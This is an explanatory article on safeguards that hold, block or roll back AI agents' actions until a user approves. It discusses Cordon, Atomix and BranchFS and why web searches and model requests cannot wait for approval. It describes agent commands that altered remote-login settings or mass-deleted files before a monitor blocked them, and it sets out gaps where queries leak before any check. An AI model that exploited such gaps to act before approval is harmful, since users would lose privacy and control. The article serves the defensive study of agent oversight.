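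In one task, a routine helper command added a line to a file that controls remote logins. The request to run the command looked harmless, but Cordon detected the change in its shadow copy and blocked it. In another, a clean-up command stayed inside the folder the agent was allowed to use, but Cordon stopped it because it deleted more files than a limit allowed.

The score is impressive, but the researchers designed the tasks around the kinds of harm that Cordon checks for, and they adapted the rival defences themselves. A limit on deletions would also stop someone who wanted to empty a folder. Cordon didn't seem to hinder the agent much on samples from two benchmarks of ordinary tasks. The agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on one, and 100% both times on the other.

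It also asks for few approvals, averaging one per task across 45 tasks when every request was approved. This is an advantage over asking about every call. Tasks took about six seconds longer on average, including the wait for approval, so the answers must have come almost immediately, whereas Marta would take longer to respond.

In 15 trials where an agent had made unwanted file changes, Cordon thoroughly rolled them back in about four milliseconds, and the work could continue every time. Two common commands in Git, a program for tracking versions of code, each left a median of 73 differences behind.

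### What Cordon does with a web search

Chen and colleagues let read-only operations run immediately. They also list network requests among the effects that Cordon holds until the commit. A web search is both a read-only operation and a network request, so both rules apply to it.

If Cordon held the search, the agent would get no results, but running it would send the query before anyone had checked the task. In the prototype, commands have no network access unless a tool's declaration asks for it. Traffic from such a tool passes through a relay on the user's computer, which allows only listed sites and keeps a record. The relay limits which sites can receive a query, but it doesn't delay the query until approval.

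Cordon builds its record of sources while the agent works, so it could use that record earlier, to check each outgoing query for a connection to a private file before the query leaves. Such a check would have caught Nadia's search for a fertility clinic, which came straight from her calendar, but it would also have caught many useful searches.

### Why a search can't wait

An agent's language model reads the result of each tool call before choosing the next step, so software that delays a call has to return a placeholder result in the meantime. For a confirmation email, a note that the message is queued is enough, because the agent would do the same thing next if the email had been sent.

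Suppose an agent needs to compare hotel prices in Lisbon, but the software delays the search and replies that the search is queued. The agent can stop, which leaves Marta with nothing to approve, or continue with made-up prices. To get real prices, it must send the request before she decides, which gives the travel site her dates.

Software can delay an effect only if the agent can continue without the real answer. Whether someone could later undo the effect is a separate question, but Atomix's classes combine the two. In its published algorithm, only tools labelled reversible return a real answer immediately. A web search would need that label to be useful, even though no later action can undo disclosing the query to the search company. If a developer labelled the search irreversible for that reason, Atomix would hold the search and give the agent a receipt instead of results.

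An agent often needs to read a file after editing it. Cordon can still delay the edit because it has the file and can work out exactly what the agent should see. It can't work out a hotel's current price, because only the hotel or its booking service knows it.

An agent may be able to delay some uses of a tool until approval but not others. An email confirming Marta's arrival can wait, but one asking the hotel whether it has a step-free entrance can't if the agent needs the answer to choose between hotels. Both emails are irreversible, so a single label for the email tool doesn't show which of them can wait.

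Reservations can often wait until approval, even though Atomix runs them immediately. The agent can work from a quoted price and leave a blank in the client's email for the booking reference. After Marta approves, the software books the room, fills in the blank and sends the email.

| Step | What the agent needs in order to continue | What the software can supply without asking anyone outside |
|---|---|---|
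| Confirm a visit by email | Nothing more than a receipt | The receipt |
| Edit a file | The edited file | A copy with the changes |
| Reserve a room after getting a quote | Often only a reference number | A blank to fill in later |
| Ask for a current price | The price | Nothing reliable |
| Look up a customer in a remote database | The customer's record | Nothing, unless it already has a copy |
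| Ask a question by email | The reply | Nothing |

### Stored copies, simulated services and early downloads

If the software already has the answer, it can supply it without sending a request. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode does this with stored copies of web pages. The earlier request that fetched each page contained no information about the user, so it could not reveal any.

This exception to the rule covers a lot of reading. Museum opening hours, product manuals and published laws rarely change within a day. Prices and room availability do, so an approval based on yesterday's figures may be worthless. An agent could plan with stored prices and make one live check after the user approves, which would cut Marta's 100 flight searches to one.

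Marta's privacy also depends on where the copy is stored. A copy on her laptop keeps her interest private. If OpenAI stores it, the museum learns nothing, but OpenAI still sees which page her agent read.

A simulated service goes further by imitating the airline's or hotel's own system. An agent can learn the rules from it, for example that a booking form requires a country code before the phone number. But the simulation can't show whether seat 14C is free this afternoon. If it returns a made-up answer, the user ends up approving a trip that may not be available. Kubernetes moved its dry runs to the real server because the local version had a similar weakness.

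Downloading data in advance makes the requests less revealing. An agent that fetches an airline's whole summer timetable shows an interest in the airline but not in a particular flight. This works for data published as one file. Hotel prices, however, depend on the arrival date and length of stay, so covering every stay of one to seven nights that begins in a 31-day month takes 31 × 7 = 217 prices for each hotel. Covering ten hotels would take 2,170 prices, and the hotels would have to answer all those requests even if the guest never came.

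An agent can also protect the user by downloading everything before it opens any private file, because its requests then can't contain anything from those files. That would work for a trip where Marta has already named the city and month. But Nadia's agent couldn't have worked in that order, because it had no reason to look up clinics until it had read her calendar.

These methods greatly reduce the number of questions an agent has to ask. To get a fresh fact that depends on the user's own details, though, the agent still has to ask whoever holds it.

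### The request to the language model

An agent needs an answer from its language model for every step, so a request to a hosted model can't wait for approval either. A stored answer can't replace a new one, because the answer depends on the user's task.

Atomix and Cordon manage tool calls. Chen and colleagues write that the code connecting Cordon to an agent "leaves the model loop unchanged", so the agent exchanges data with the model as before. In the outage example, Cordon would stop the API key from reaching Slack, but if a hosted model had read the logs, its provider would have received the key before Cordon checked the Slack message.

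Delaying tool calls would therefore have done nothing for Heppner, whose notes went straight to the model's provider.

### Undoing file changes

*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) focuses on files, where undoing works best. Its file system, BranchFS, is meant for agents that try several solutions at once, such as three different fixes for the same bug. BranchFS gives each attempt its own view of the project and copies a file only when an attempt changes it, so starting an attempt takes about a third of a millisecond whether the project has 100 files or 10,000. The first attempt to succeed can commit its changes, after which the others can no longer commit theirs.

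An attempt can also start programs, and a program that keeps running after its attempt has failed could interfere with other attempts. Wang and Zheng propose a new Linux command that would separate the programs of different attempts and shut them down reliably. They haven't built it yet, so their prototype isolates only files.

The prototype doesn't cover network traffic either, and aborting an attempt doesn't undo it. Suppose each of the three bug fixes installs a package from the internet. BranchFS can delete the installed files from the two failed attempts, but the site that supplied the packages has already received three requests. The more solutions the agent tries, the more it sends out, even though the user keeps only one.

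As future work, Wang and Zheng suggest holding external actions until the commit. That would suit a message announcing the fix, but not the package installation, because the agent has to run the package to test its solution. A local store of packages would be more useful for the installation, since a published version normally doesn't change.

The Atomix test has a similar gap. Mohammadi and colleagues ran Atomix with up to 16 competing plans and found nothing left over from the losing ones. They checked temporary storage, files, database rows and a mailbox, but didn't count the requests the losing plans had sent.

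### How rare rollback is

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) proposes more broadly that agents should meet the standards databases set for transactions. Under its formal definition, the system reverses or compensates for intermediate effects after a failure so that "no invalid side effects remain". Elsewhere the paper limits this guarantee to recoverable effects, and only the limited guarantee could hold. The paper's own system keeps failed attempts out of the agent's memory. This stops a mistake from spreading to later steps, but a company that received a request during a failed attempt still has it.

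Many systems can't undo even their own changes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information from one session to the next. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving information and 200 with writing it, but only 27, or about 6%, offered any way to roll back. None reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required after an agent's stored information was corrupted.

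These figures are estimates, according to Ding and colleagues, and don't describe agent software in general. They searched specifically for work on rollback and related safeguards, so a poorly aimed search probably isn't the only reason the count is low. The 27 also combine three abilities: restoring the agent's own records, cancelling the finished parts of an interrupted task, and undoing something in the outside world, such as a payment. The last is the rarest, which is a good reason to hold a payment until the user approves it instead of counting on a refund.
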